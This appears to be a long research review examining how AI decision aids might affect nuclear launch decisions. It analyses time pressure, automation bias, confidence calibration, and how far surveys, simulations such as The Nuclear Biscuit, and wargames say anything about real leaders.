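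### What the studies did with time

| Study | Time limit | Work to do within the limit | When the AI's advice appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burga | 1 minute 45 seconds per crisis | Judge 25 indicators and decide whether to launch | With the indicators |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 10 seconds in easier rounds, 7 in harder ones | Identify an aircraft | After the first answer |
| The Nuclear Biscuit, a launch simulation | About 15 minutes | Take in the alert, question advisers and choose a response | No AI aid |

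Everyone in Burga's experiment had the same time limit, so it cannot show how time pressure affected decisions. The reliable AI's effect on launches might have been larger with a 30-second limit or vanished with a ten-minute one. Burga's summary also gives no response times, so it doesn't show whether the AI made people decide sooner.

The 105-second limit may have been tighter for people who had the AI, because they also had its report to read. Without counting time to choose an answer, the limit allowed 4.2 seconds for each of the 25 indicators, or 3.4 seconds if reading the report took 20 seconds. Some people may have followed the AI partly because reading its report left them less time to check it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the group that had seen the AI fail got the same report and launched about as rarely as people with no AI. But members of that group may have saved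 time by skipping the report.

Burga lists time pressure among the reasons why real leaders might defer to an AI more than the participants did. The participants had less time than a president, who might have seven minutes, but a president would have more to check. Burga points out that a real aid might analyse thousands of indicators. Checking even 1,000 of them in seven minutes would allow less than half a second for each. A president could not check such an aid's work and could only ask someone else whether to believe it.

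Horowitz and Kahn used two time limits in the aircraft task, but the five seven-second rounds came after the five ten-second rounds and also hid more of the aircraft. The slight rise in switching in the seven-second rounds could therefore be due to the shorter time, the worse view, or the effect of having already done five rounds. The rise was about the same for human and AI advice, so there is little sign that time pressure made people favour AI advice.

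Horowitz and Kahn did not separate these effects because they considered it well established that time limits increase automation bias. They cite earlier research, including studies of medical decisions and of people monitoring automated equipment. They report no response times, so it is unclear whether people who took the advice did so quickly or after some thought.

### Hurry could strengthen trust or distrust

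Time pressure should increase automation bias if people who are short of time follow the AI's suggestions without checking them. But people who distrust the AI can also save time by ignoring it.

A simple model shows the difference. Suppose that people who check the advice always find out whether it is right. People who don't check follow it at a fixed rate, which is 80% if they trust the AI and 20% if they don't. Let *c* be the share who check and *t* the rate at which the others follow the advice:

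**Wrong advice followed = (1 − *c*) × *t***

**Right advice rejected = (1 − *c*) × (1 − *t*)**

| People | Share who check the advice | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting, with plenty of time | 60% | 32% | 8% |
| Trusting, in a hurry | 20% | 64% | 16% |
| Distrustful, with plenty of time | 60% | 8% | 32% |
| Distrustful, in a hurry | 20% | 16% | 64% |

These numbers are invented, and real checking is less reliable than in this example. Time pressure doubles both errors in both groups here, and which error is more common depends on how people felt about the AI beforehand. An experiment that found more automation bias under time pressure among people who like AI might find mostly algorithm aversion among sceptical officers. Researchers who gave participants only wrong advice would miss the cases where people reject correct advice.

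When the time limit applies also matters. In the aircraft task, it applied to people's first answer, before they saw any advice. It therefore made their own judgement worse and gave them a good reason to listen to the adviser, but it did not test how well people examine advice in a hurry. Burga's participants saw the indicators and the AI's report together, so the time limit directly restricted their checking.

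Some designers might want leaders to commit to a view before seeing the AI's, so that the AI can't shape their first impression. This would take time in a crisis. A president who spent four of seven minutes forming an independent view would have three left to consider the AI's, and might then defend the first answer because it was on record. Neither Burga nor Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether people saw the advice before or after giving their own answers, so their studies can't show whether the extra step is worth the time.

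AI can also slow people down, at least when it is in charge. In that case, the professionals in Whyte's study asked for more intelligence, according to the VCU Wilder School. Getting it would take minutes, but the delay may be worthwhile if the answer exposes a false alarm.

### Fifteen minutes as president

Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg built a virtual-reality simulation called The Nuclear Biscuit, named after the card that carries the president's launch codes. In *'15 minutes to save the world'*, Borger (2021) describes playing it. A siren sounds in the Oval Office, and a military officer leads the player to an underground room. Warning sensors have detected 299 missiles leaving Russia, most likely heading for American missile silos, and an estimated two million Americans will die. A general on a screen says that the country will lose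 all its land-based missiles unless the president acts before the clock reaches zero.

The officer then lays out three options on paper. The smallest strike would kill 5–15 million Russians, the middle one 10–25 million and the largest 30–45 million.

Borger had 12 minutes and 44 seconds left when the general first pointed out the clock, and much of that time went to things other than deciding. A Secret Service officer talked about evacuation while another voice described the attack. The siren sounded for several minutes before Borger remembered that a president could order someone to turn it off.

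Borger asked one useful question, whether a cyberattack could have caused the warning, and the aides could not rule it out. The national security adviser, who had been stuck in traffic, recalled a recent report that the warning network had repelled a cyberattack. Borger rejected all three options and ordered retaliation only if missiles landed and the attack was confirmed, then froze for the last few minutes. An AI aid would have saved time if it had raised the possibility of a cyberattack at the start, but it might not have if it had just added a fourth opinion to the discussion.

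Kütt told Borger that most players picked an "escalatory option" and that very few decided not to respond. In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, an interview with Weiner, Riles reports that two-thirds of participants launched nuclear weapons, even when warned of a possible false alarm. The remaining third is more than "very few", so the two accounts may cover different groups of players or count delayed responses differently. Riles also puts the time to decide at seven minutes, presumably because the alert and briefing take up the rest.

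Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington played in the research sessions between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. There were also demonstrations for officials. Global Zero's *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR* describes one in Munich where players could question advisers throughout the 15 minutes. Weiner and Kütt describe the research as one experiment and two "controlled observations", and conclude that it casts doubt on whether a president would decide rationally.

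Weiner told Borger that players wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway, and that some seemed to choose an option just to end the experience. If so, a confident recommendation from an AI could give a leader an easy way to escape the pressure, and the quick decision would look efficient to anyone who measured only the time. The simulation can't show whether this would happen, because all the advisers were human. They weren't a neutral comparison either, since one aide asked Borger how a president who failed to respond could face the country.

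### The clock or the menu?

The high launch rate may be due as much to the options on the three sheets of paper as to time pressure. Weiner later ran a survey experiment in which some people were offered only nuclear strikes, while others were also offered the option not to launch. More people declined to launch when that option was listed, according to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. Many of them would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest casualties. Weiner thinks people in a crisis lack the presence of mind to ask for an option that isn't listed. Participants may also have assumed that only the listed options were allowed.

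Software that quickly draws up options also determines which ones a hurried leader sees, and a longer list isn't necessarily safer. Scientific American describes another survey, by Paul Slovic, Daniel Post and colleagues, in which some people who had refused to kill 100,000 civilians with a nuclear weapon changed their minds when the list also included a strike that would kill two million. The smaller strike looked better by comparison. An AI that produced a dozen strike plans in a few seconds could have the same effect without recommending any of them.

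In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente propose listing "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page as the strike options, in the same format. They also recommend deliberate "friction", such as checklists and independent challenges, to make room for slower reasoning. Friction takes time, which is the strongest argument for an aid that shortens the analysis. If an AI saved two minutes, a government could use them to check whether the warning was genuine. But the government would have to require that check in advance, because a frightened leader might skip it.

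*Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025), a data deposit, may already contain data on how people use their time without an AI, which is the baseline for judging any aid. It includes transcripts of what participants did in the simulation and said in interviews afterwards. If the transcripts record when things happened, researchers could measure how soon each player asked about a false alarm and whether those who asked early launched less often.

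### Testing time and AI together

To find out whether an AI aid saves time, researchers would have to randomly assign both the aid and the time limit. Participants would face a possible missile attack and have either two minutes or seven to decide, roughly the range from Lewis's lower estimate to Blair's upper one. Half the participants under each time limit would have an AI aid. They would all click separate buttons to open satellite data, radar reports and messages from advisers, so the computer could record what they opened and for how long, whom they consulted, and when they decided.

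Reading the AI's report would take time, so some participants without the AI should get a neutral text of the same length. This would separate the effect of the advice from the effect of having more to read. The warning should be false for half of the participants, and everyone should be able to decide before time runs out.

The result of most interest is how much time pressure changes the AI's effect on launches:

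**Effect of time pressure on the AI's influence = (AI − no AI, with two minutes) − (AI − no AI, with seven minutes)**

Each term is the share of people who launch. If the AI added 22 percentage points with two minutes and 11 with seven, time pressure would have doubled its influence. The four views predict different results:

| View | How people with the AI would spend their time | What the shorter limit would do |
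|---|---|---|
| AI warnings push people towards a strike | Open less evidence and decide sooner | Increase launches after false warnings |
| People distrust AI and act more cautiously | Open more evidence and consult more people, if they have time | Make people reject more of the AI's correct warnings |
| AI alone does not raise nuclear risk | Find the important evidence sooner and consider more responses | Affect people with and without the AI about equally |
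| The danger lies in what the AI recommends | Depends on the recommendation | Strengthen the effect of the advice, whether it is to strike or to wait |

If the AI always recommended a strike, the first and last views would predict much the same result. It should therefore advise half of the participants who have it to wait. If hurried participants followed advice to wait as readily as advice to strike, the AI could prevent a launch as easily as cause one.

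The test on launches would need about 350 people in each of the four main groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 22 and 11 points, assuming that 9% launch without the AI at either limit. Splitting the groups further by the AI's recommendation or by whether the warning was true would require more people, and nobody is likely to recruit even 350 officials per group. Decision time is easier to study because each participant provides a time in seconds and a record of what they opened, while a launch decision is only a yes or a no. With 50 officials in each group, researchers could reliably detect a difference in decision time of a little over half a standard deviation. That could show whether an AI makes officials stop looking at the evidence much sooner, even if the study was too small to show whether they launch more often.

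## What AI advice does to confidence and to the accuracy of judgement

A leader who feels sure after reading an AI's assessment will probably ask fewer questions, which can do harm if the leader's judgement has not become more accurate to match. In recent laboratory experiments with puzzles and quizzes, AI advice often raised people's confidence by more than their accuracy, and sometimes confidence rose while accuracy fell. The military and nuclear studies mostly measured how likely people thought an attack was, or whether they changed an answer, rather than how sure they were of their own decisions.

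### Confidence in the choice and trust in the aid

If an AI puts the chance of an attack at 67%, that figure is the aid's stated confidence. Trust in the aid is how much the president believes the figure, and confidence in the choice is how sure the president feels about waiting or launching. A president could think an attack quite possible and still be certain that waiting is right.

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports an experiment that randomly gave some participants AI advice on a planning task. Those participants became more confident in the AI, but no more confident in themselves than people who worked alone. They did use the advice, since 25% of their plans were more than 80% similar to the AI's output, compared with 1% of the plans people wrote without it.

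### Calibration and the Brier score

Nobody can check calibration from a single judgement, because a 70% forecast that fails may just have been unlucky. Over many judgements, researchers often use the Brier score:

**Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²**

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better. Suppose an aid issues ten warnings, assigns each a 90% probability, and six are true. Its score is 0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0)², or 0.33. Assigning 50% to every warning, which gives no information about whether the event will happen, would have scored better, at 0.25.

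An aid that gave all ten warnings a 60% probability would be perfectly calibrated but almost useless, because it would not distinguish true warnings from false ones. Its score would be 0.24, hardly better than 0.25. An aid that gave 90% to the six true warnings and 10% to the four false ones would score 0.01.

Security officials are badly calibrated even without AI. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 judgements by nearly 1,900 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials estimated the chance that statements about international affairs were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. The Brier score for those judgements alone would be about 0.35, worse than the 0.25 they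 would have got by answering 50% every time.

The officials also tended to believe things that were false. Their estimates were off by 33 percentage points for statements they rated 90% likely and by 22 points for those they rated 10% likely. If the same bias affects how officials judge missile warnings, they may overestimate the chance that an attack is under way. However, these were quick survey answers rather than considered intelligence assessments, and two minutes of training significantly reduced the overconfidence.

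### When following a false alarm is not an error

A person can follow a false alarm without reasoning badly. Imagine an aid that detects 90% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 5% of the crises in which no attack is coming. How far to believe an alarm also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. This table applies Bayes' rule to 10,000 crises:

| | If 10% of crises lead to an attack | If 1% do |
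|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 900 | 90 |
| False alarms | 450 | 495 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | 900 ÷ 1,350 = 67% | 90 ÷ 585 = 15% |

Burga's participants tended to launch when they put the risk of attack above about 61%. If the prior chance of attack was 10%, an alarm from the aid would raise it to about two in three, so someone with that threshold would launch. One time in three, that launch would start a nuclear war when no attack was coming. The person would still have given the aid the right weight, so anyone who objects to the launch has to object to the threshold.

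If the chance of an attack was 1% before the aid's warning, the person deciding should wait. Someone who launched might be mistaking the aid's 90% detection rate for a 90% chance of attack. That would be an error even if an attack was coming.

### Were the participants in the North Korea experiment biased?

Burga's participants got a probability from the AI instead of an alarm, and had to decide how much to trust it. Those with the reliable AI had seen it get four practice crises right, which is weak evidence of its reliability. An aid that fails 53% of the time still has about a 5% chance (0.47⁴) of getting four in a row right, so by the usual 95% standard, participants could not rule out a failure rate that high.

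That is a worst case, and a best guess would put more trust in the AI. Someone who began by thinking every success rate equally likely would, after four successes, put the chance of a fifth at (4 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or 83%. This person might also think the indicators alone suggest a 20% risk. The right estimate would then be the AI's 67% if the AI is working and 20% if it is not, which gives a combined estimate of 0.83 × 67% + 0.17 × 20%, or about 59%.

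Burga's curve implies that nearly half of people would launch at 59%, just below the threshold. Only 31% of the group did, so explaining their launch rate doesn't require assuming any special faith in machines.

But this calculation ignores the mismatch between the AI's high risk figure and the indicators behind it, which participants could see in full and which looked fairly calm. A working AI should seldom report a high risk from calm indicators, while a faulty one might do so often. If the rates were one in ten for a working AI and one in two for a faulty one, the mismatch would cut the chance that the AI is working from 83% to 50%, and the combined estimate would drop to about 44%, well below the threshold. These rates are invented, but any reasonable ones would lower the estimate.

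The participants who launched were probably reasoning plausibly from the AI's record but thinking too little about why its advice conflicted with what they could see. This is a mild form of automation bias rather than blind obedience.

### What the cadets' response to testing shows

The West Point cadets saw a label describing each adviser's testing but no track record. They switched answers nearly twice as often for well-tested advisers as for those still in testing, which Kahn and colleagues see as a sign of good calibration.

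In the experiment, however, the label was unrelated to accuracy. Kahn and colleagues randomly decided whether each piece of advice was right, so both kinds of adviser were right about half the time. Cadets gained nothing by favouring the well-tested advisers. Civilians treated the two kinds almost alike, which better matched the advisers' similar accuracy.

The cadets could not have known this, but the result shows only that they respond to a sign of reliability. To test whether their trust matches an adviser's actual reliability, researchers would have to make the label informative, for example by having advisers labelled well-tested give the right answer 90% of the time and the others 60%.

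What people say about AI is also a poor guide to whether they will follow its wrong advice. Cadets followed wrong advice much less often than civilians, yet the two groups reported similar trust in AI, averaging 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. They differed more on the statement that AI is more accurate than humans. Among civilians, agreement exceeded disagreement by about 27 percentage points, while among cadets disagreement exceeded agreement by about 7.

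### Confidence can rise without accuracy

Three groups of researchers have recently measured confidence and accuracy together. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people reasoning problems that each had a tempting wrong answer. They let about two-thirds of the participants consult a chatbot, which they had instructed to give the wrong answer about half the time.

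Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked participants about small visual details in films and let them decline to answer. The AI almost always got these questions wrong. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 people solve visual puzzles alone, then showed them the AI's answer and finally an explanation of it.

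| Experiment | Comparison | Correct answers | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave | No AI → AI that was wrong about half the time | 46% → 51% | 65 → 77 out of 100 |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | No AI → AI that was almost always wrong | 28% → 10% | 30 → 76 out of 100 |
| Cohen and colleagues | No AI → AI's answer | 37% → 50% | 3.66 → 3.61 out of 5 |
| Cohen and colleagues | AI's answer → answer with explanation | 50% → 49% | 3.61 → 3.81 out of 5 |

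In Shaw and Nave's experiment, the 51% accuracy is an average of 71% when the chatbot was right and about 32% when it was wrong. The gap between confidence and accuracy widened from about 20 points to 26. People whose chatbot made more mistakes were not significantly less confident.

The film experiment produced the most dramatic figures, but its design made them likely. People may reasonably expect a chatbot to know about films, and the researchers picked questions it would get wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that a usually accurate AI might have a different effect.

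The results on declining to answer may matter more for a crisis. Participants declined 17% of the time without the AI and 1% with it. When a wrong answer cost them ten cents, the rates were 21% and 2%. In a later experiment the advice appeared automatically, as it might on a command-post screen, and the rate fell from 35% to 1%. For a president, the nearest equivalent to declining is deciding that the evidence isn't good enough yet and waiting for the ground radars. An AI that made leaders less willing to do that could be dangerous even if it never recommended a strike, though a ten-cent penalty is a poor stand-in for the stakes of a nuclear crisis.

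Cohen and colleagues found that the AI's answer made people more accurate without making them more confident. Their confidence rose only when they read the explanation, which had no effect on their accuracy.

None of these experiments compared AI advice with human advice, but Bogert and colleagues did in their first crowd-counting experiment, where the advice was always correct. On the first photograph, before anyone had seen any advice, the group due to get advice from an algorithm and the group due to get it from a crowd of people were about equally confident. Across all the photographs, people in the algorithm group were more confident in their initial guesses and spent slightly less time on them, but those guesses were not significantly more accurate. A run of good advice from a machine may therefore make people more confident even in judgements they make without it.

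### Do percentages and explanations help?

Designers could try to prevent overconfidence by having the aid show how unsure it is. Language models can easily state a confidence level, as those in *AI Arms and Influence* did for every forecast of the enemy's next move. These levels help only if they are calibrated, and *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites research showing that modern neural networks are often confident when they are wrong.

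People respond to an AI's stated confidence. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own decisions about a quarter of a point higher, on a seven-point scale, when the AI was more certain. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people who had worked with a highly confident AI stayed more confident in themselves after it was gone. Feedback on their answers only partly corrected this.

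Showing an AI's uncertainty can also have side effects. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people hard medical questions and an AI that answered half of them correctly. Some people saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, some for each step of the reasoning and some for each word. Scores for the whole answer or for each step made people less confident in their own answers. Only scores for each word made people more likely to agree with the AI. No version reliably improved accuracy.

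People who saw a score for each step also checked outside sources less, perhaps because the scores themselves felt like a check. A nuclear decision aid that rated the reliability of every indicator might likewise make users less likely to ask for independent confirmation.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews research that found a similar problem with cautious wording, which made people accept less of the AI's advice, whether it was good or bad. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites evidence that an AI's overall accuracy affects trust more than the confidence score on each prediction. That fits Burga's result, where the same 67% was persuasive or not depending on the AI's record. The 2025 paper also cites a study in which an AI that overstated its confidence improved people's accuracy. This could happen if people were giving a good aid too little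 weight.

*AI, Take the Wheel* cites more encouraging research, in which people made better decisions when they saw a range as well as a single estimate, and in which explanations helped by showing where the AI might fail.

Explanations also seem to work better for some tasks than others. In Cohen and colleagues' second experiment, 100 people solved visual puzzles, and neither explanations nor probabilities helped significantly more than the AI's answer alone. In their third, which used verbal logic questions from the US law school admission test, explanations written by a language model raised accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the AI's own 60%. Participants corrected 47.5% of the AI's mistakes with the explanation and 27.5% without it. With only 20 people per group, the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

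One likely reason for the difference is that readers could check a verbal argument against the question in front of them. A president could likewise check a written argument that radio silence suggests an attack, but could not check an explanation of satellite data without seeing the data. In the Israeli targeting study, explanations made officers less averse to the AI, but this doesn't show that their judgement improved.

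The clearest improvement came from feedback. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned money for correct answers and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, and accepted slightly more of its right ones. They had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. Warning crews could get this kind of practice in exercises, but real crises are too rare to provide it.

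### An illusion of certainty?

The conference paper *Devil on the Shoulder* argues that decision aids may create "illusions of certainty" and so favour aggression. The laboratory results support the claim about certainty, at least for everyday questions with little at stake.

Some accounts overstate the evidence. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) applies Shaw and Nave's findings to military judgement and reports that people rely on an AI "even when they know it's wrong". Participants in the experiments could have caught the chatbot's mistakes by working through the problems themselves, but following a wrong answer doesn't show that they knew it was wrong.

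The link from certainty to aggression is weaker still. Participants with the reliable AI in Burga's experiment gave higher risk estimates and launched more often, but a higher risk estimate is not the same as greater certainty. Someone whose estimate rises from 20% to 60% goes from thinking an attack unlikely to being almost undecided. If that is what happened, the AI led people to strike by making them less sure that they were safe. They may still have felt certain that launching was right, but Burga's summary doesn't report a measure of that certainty.

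Other crisis studies also show little sign of false certainty. Professionals in Whyte's simulations felt less certain when an AI was in charge, and security professionals surveyed by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser became more cautious when they read numerical probabilities.

A well-calibrated estimate of 67% from an AI would be better than the estimates of officials who say they are 90% sure and are right 57% of the time. But a warning team might convert the 67% into a confidence rating of "high" before it reached the president, who would then not know that there was a one-in-three chance that no attack was coming.

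## Can hypothetical crises tell us about a real launch decision?

Sceptics doubt that survey answers reveal much about a real launch decision, because the conditions are so different. Burga's participants decided alone, after reading a short text about a crisis they knew was invented, and their choices had no real consequences. A president would have advisers and procedures, would be afraid, and would be responsible for the deaths a strike caused. Burga partly agrees with the sceptics, and thinks it very likely that people would behave differently in a real crisis.

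Defenders of these experiments usually argue that they are meant to show what causes people to launch more or less often, not to predict how often leaders would launch. On this view, the 31% figure matters less than the finding that people followed a trusted aid and ignored one they had seen fail.

Real false alarms can't settle whether hypothetical crises tell us about real launch decisions. The alarms of 1980 and 1983 both ended without a launch, but the chance of that would have been nearly half even if each alarm had a 31% chance of leading to one. Neither alarm reached the point where a leader had to decide whether to launch.

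### How much the wording matters

For *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino ran a survey experiment in July 2015 to test whether Americans would repeat President Truman's decision to bomb Hiroshima. Respondents read a news story in which Iran attacks an American warship and Congress declares war. The president can send troops to Tehran, which would kill 20,000 Americans, or try to end the war by bombing the city of Mashhad. According to The Journalist's Resource's *Americans largely support using nukes, even against civilians*, each of the 780 respondents read about one of three attacks: a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, a nuclear strike that would kill two million, or a conventional attack that would kill 100,000.

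About 56% preferred the smaller nuclear strike to the ground war, and about 48% preferred the larger one. But Scientific American reports that about 59% would support a president who had ordered the strike, whichever size it was. For the larger strike, roughly one person in nine would have backed a decision they would not have made themselves. Responses also depended on the alternatives offered. When respondents could choose a diplomatic settlement that removed Iran's supreme leader from power without prosecuting him, about as many chose it as chose the smaller nuclear strike.

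Critics think the questions produced some of this support, and OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump* suggests that their structure may explain the results. According to UMass Amherst, a team including political scientist Charli Carpenter repeated the survey with the most neutral question they could write and got what she considers a more accurate answer. The team's related paper, *Breaking Bad* (2020), found that merely asking Americans for their preferences about war crimes worsened their understanding of the rules of war. These criticisms concern attacks on civilians in general, nuclear or not.

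In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) reused the Iran story with 2,957 American adults from an online survey platform. They randomly varied how many American troops would die in the ground war and how many Iranians a nuclear strike would kill.

| American deaths if the ground war continues | Preferred a strike killing 100,000 civilians | Preferred a strike killing two million |
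|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 40,000 | 50% | 35.9% |

Support for the smaller strike rose by a factor of 3.6, the same as the effect of the reliable AI in Burga's experiment. This is consistent with careful answers, because saving 40,000 soldiers is a reason to prefer a strike, whatever one thinks of it. But anyone who wants to use the percentages should worry that support, even with 40,000 troops at risk, was lower than Sagan and Valentino's earlier study had found with 20,000. The surveys were nine years apart and recruited people differently, but both asked Americans about almost the same story.

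Another result is harder to defend as good reasoning. In one version, a strike reduced expected American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000, and in another it reduced them from 8,000 to zero. Both strikes saved 8,000 soldiers, but Slovic and colleagues found less support for the one after which 12,000 were still expected to die.

The other result is that the strike people saw first changed whether some of them would use nuclear weapons when asked again. Everyone made a second choice, this time among the ground war, the smaller strike and the larger strike. Both halves of the sample now had the same three options and differed only in which strike they had seen first. Among people who had first seen the larger strike, 40.0% chose one of the two strikes, compared with 32.2% of those who had first seen the smaller one. With about 1,240 people in each half, the 95% interval for this gap runs from roughly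 4 to 12 points.

The published figures also weaken the claim, reported in Scientific American before publication, that listing a deadlier strike increases support for a smaller one. When people who had seen only the smaller strike were also offered the larger one, 39 switched from the ground war to the smaller strike, but 36 switched the other way. Support rose much more among people who had first seen only the larger strike, but many of them may simply have thought that two million deaths were too many and 100,000 were not.

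### Can the direction of an effect be trusted?

If percentages are this unstable, the case for experiments depends on the direction of effects being more reliable, which it often is. In both the smaller-strike and larger-strike versions, support rose with the number of American troops at risk, among Democrats and Republicans alike.

But the direction of a difference between groups can reverse from one version of a survey to another. Women supported a nuclear strike more often than men in all ten versions that gave a number of American deaths and reduced it to zero, but less often in the two versions that gave no number. Researchers who ran only one kind of survey would have reached a confident but incomplete conclusion about which sex is more willing to use nuclear weapons.

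The same could happen with AI advice if it affects people in opposite ways:

**Average effect = share who trust the aid × effect on them + share who distrust it × effect on them**

An experiment could be wrong about even the direction of an AI warning's effect on leaders if its participants trust the AI more than leaders do. Suppose a warning raises the launch rate by 30 percentage points among people who trust the AI and lowers it by 10 among people who don't, perhaps because they suspect that someone has tampered with it. The launch rate would rise by 20 points in a sample where 75% trust the AI, but fall by 2 points among leaders of whom only 20% trust it, even though people with the same attitude to the AI react the same way in both groups.

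A direction is therefore safest to generalise when it appears in very different kinds of people. Burga's result has not had that test.

Even a perfect average for leaders would be a poor guide to what a particular president would do. Slovic and colleagues asked respondents about eight attitudes that the researchers associate with punishment, such as support for the death penalty. People who held at least five of them were almost five times as likely to prefer a nuclear strike as people who held one or none. A real launch decision would depend on one person, who might hold many of these attitudes or few.

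### What a wargame adds

Lin-Greenberg and colleagues argue that people in wargames behave more like real decision-makers than people in surveys do. As Tecott summarises their case, games are more immersive, elite players are more like real leaders than typical survey respondents are, players interact as real officials would, and they face the consequences of their own decisions.

Only some of these advantages are specific to games. Researchers can also survey elites, as the studies of British MPs show. Several of the wargames in this field lack the last advantage because they were designed to work as experiments. The rival in the CSIS games escalated whatever the players did, and in the cyber games nobody decided how the enemy would respond to a team's plan. This made the games comparable, but it also meant that players could not make a crisis worse by choosing badly.

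Lin-Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between making a game immersive and isolating a cause. Rautenbach's *Play to prevent* (2025) proposes managing it with simplified games that researchers can repeat dozens or hundreds of times, with and without an AI decision aid. That would be a change, because most wargames are descriptive or correlational and can't reveal causes, according to an article in Lawfare.

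Tecott points out that games can be more realistic than surveys but still not realistic enough to support claims about the real world, and calls it "a leap" to assume that players would act the same way with millions of lives at stake.

She also questions the advice of Lin-Greenberg and colleagues to use games to explain outcomes, not to predict them. She argues that if a game shows what caused a choice, it should improve predictions about similar choices, at least as probabilities. Her objection applies equally to the defence of surveys. A government could not use the finding that trust in an AI causes launches if researchers protected it from criticism by saying that it implies nothing about real leaders.

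The pressure missing from a hypothetical crisis could make people either more or less willing to launch. According to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017), Sagan and Valentino wrote that a thought experiment could not recreate the urgency and emotion of 1945, and concluded that theirs was a conservative test of the willingness to use nuclear weapons. That assumes real emotion would make people more willing, but horror at the order they were about to give might make them less so.

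Anderson (2022), in *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations*, quotes Robert Kennedy's view after the Cuban Missile Crisis that the pressure of a crisis "does strange things to a human being". Some of the people Kennedy watched found strengths they had not known they had, and others were overwhelmed. If that is typical, real pressure would make behaviour more varied as well as shifting the average, and an experiment with calm participants would understate the chance of an extreme choice.

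Scenarios can also make nuclear use too easy by leaving out politics. In such scenarios, participants can choose to launch without having to think about allies, legislators or their place in history. *Politically unthinkable* argues that designers should include the political obstacles that leaders have faced in real crises and wars.

### Officials who played at nuclear war

Old American wargames offer the best chance to observe real officials considering nuclear use. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button*, used declassified records to examine why players held back from using nuclear weapons. The evidence came from 26 games between 1958 and 1972, according to Ludvik's (2019) review, *Article Review 120*. Some players were very senior officials, such as the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy.

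| Reason for not using nuclear weapons | Games in which players gave it |
|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation or escalation | 12 |
| Nuclear weapons would not be useful | 9 |
| Damage to reputation | 8 |
| Ethics | 3 |
| Setting a precedent | 1 |

In one game, the designers tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and safe to use as possible, but the players still could not see how using them would deter further attacks.

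These officials were much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s, which suggests that surveys of the public exaggerate how readily leaders would use nuclear weapons. But in an interview with the Hoover Institution, Jacquelyn Schneider says many undergraduates play her games much as experienced officials do, and that expertise matters less in games about broad strategy than in technical ones. She has found larger differences between players from different countries. Officers in South America, which has no nuclear states, were more likely than NATO players to attack an enemy's nuclear forces early.

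The reasons officials gave for restraint in Pauly's records may matter more for AI than the restraint itself. Most of the Americans who opposed both nuclear and conventional bombing in Sagan and Valentino's survey thought it unethical, while the officials mostly talked about consequences. An AI aid could undermine reasons based on consequences. A leader who holds back for fear of retaliation might stop holding back if an AI reported that it had found all the enemy's missiles, but the report would give no new reason to strike to a leader who thinks the strike is wrong.

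Ludvik finds about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable, and notes that Pauly's online appendix describes most of the scenarios in only a few words. One is listed only as a "Poland crisis". If it resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, in which NATO did not intervene, there was no restraint to explain. The games also did not include an AI decision aid.

Wargames can occasionally be compared with real events. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a Pentagon official who had taken part in games designed by the strategist Thomas Schelling remarked that "this crisis sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". In the Sigma games of 1964, which Schneider describes in the Hoover interview, senior members of the Johnson administration played out a gradually escalating war in Vietnam. The games showed that the war would be long, expensive and unpopular, but the same people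 then recommended much the same policy in real life.

That forecast was accurate largely because of the control team, which decided how well bombing worked and how the public reacted. The players' behaviour is better evidence for the method, because they made similar choices in the games and in office. But they had days to think in the games and months in the war, so their consistency is little evidence of how people would make a decision in seven minutes. People also tend to remember the games that came true.

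### Would leaders rely on the aid more or less?

Burga gives several reasons why automation bias might be weaker in a real crisis than in the experiment. If people follow a machine mainly to save effort, they should make more effort when a mistake could start a nuclear war. Compared with the participants, senior leaders may also be more willing to think hard, better at keeping details in mind, more sceptical of AI, or more reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

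Other differences could make the bias stronger. Stress, complexity and lack of time make it harder to think clearly. A real aid could draw on thousands of indicators, and its users might have months or years of good experience with it instead of four practice rounds.

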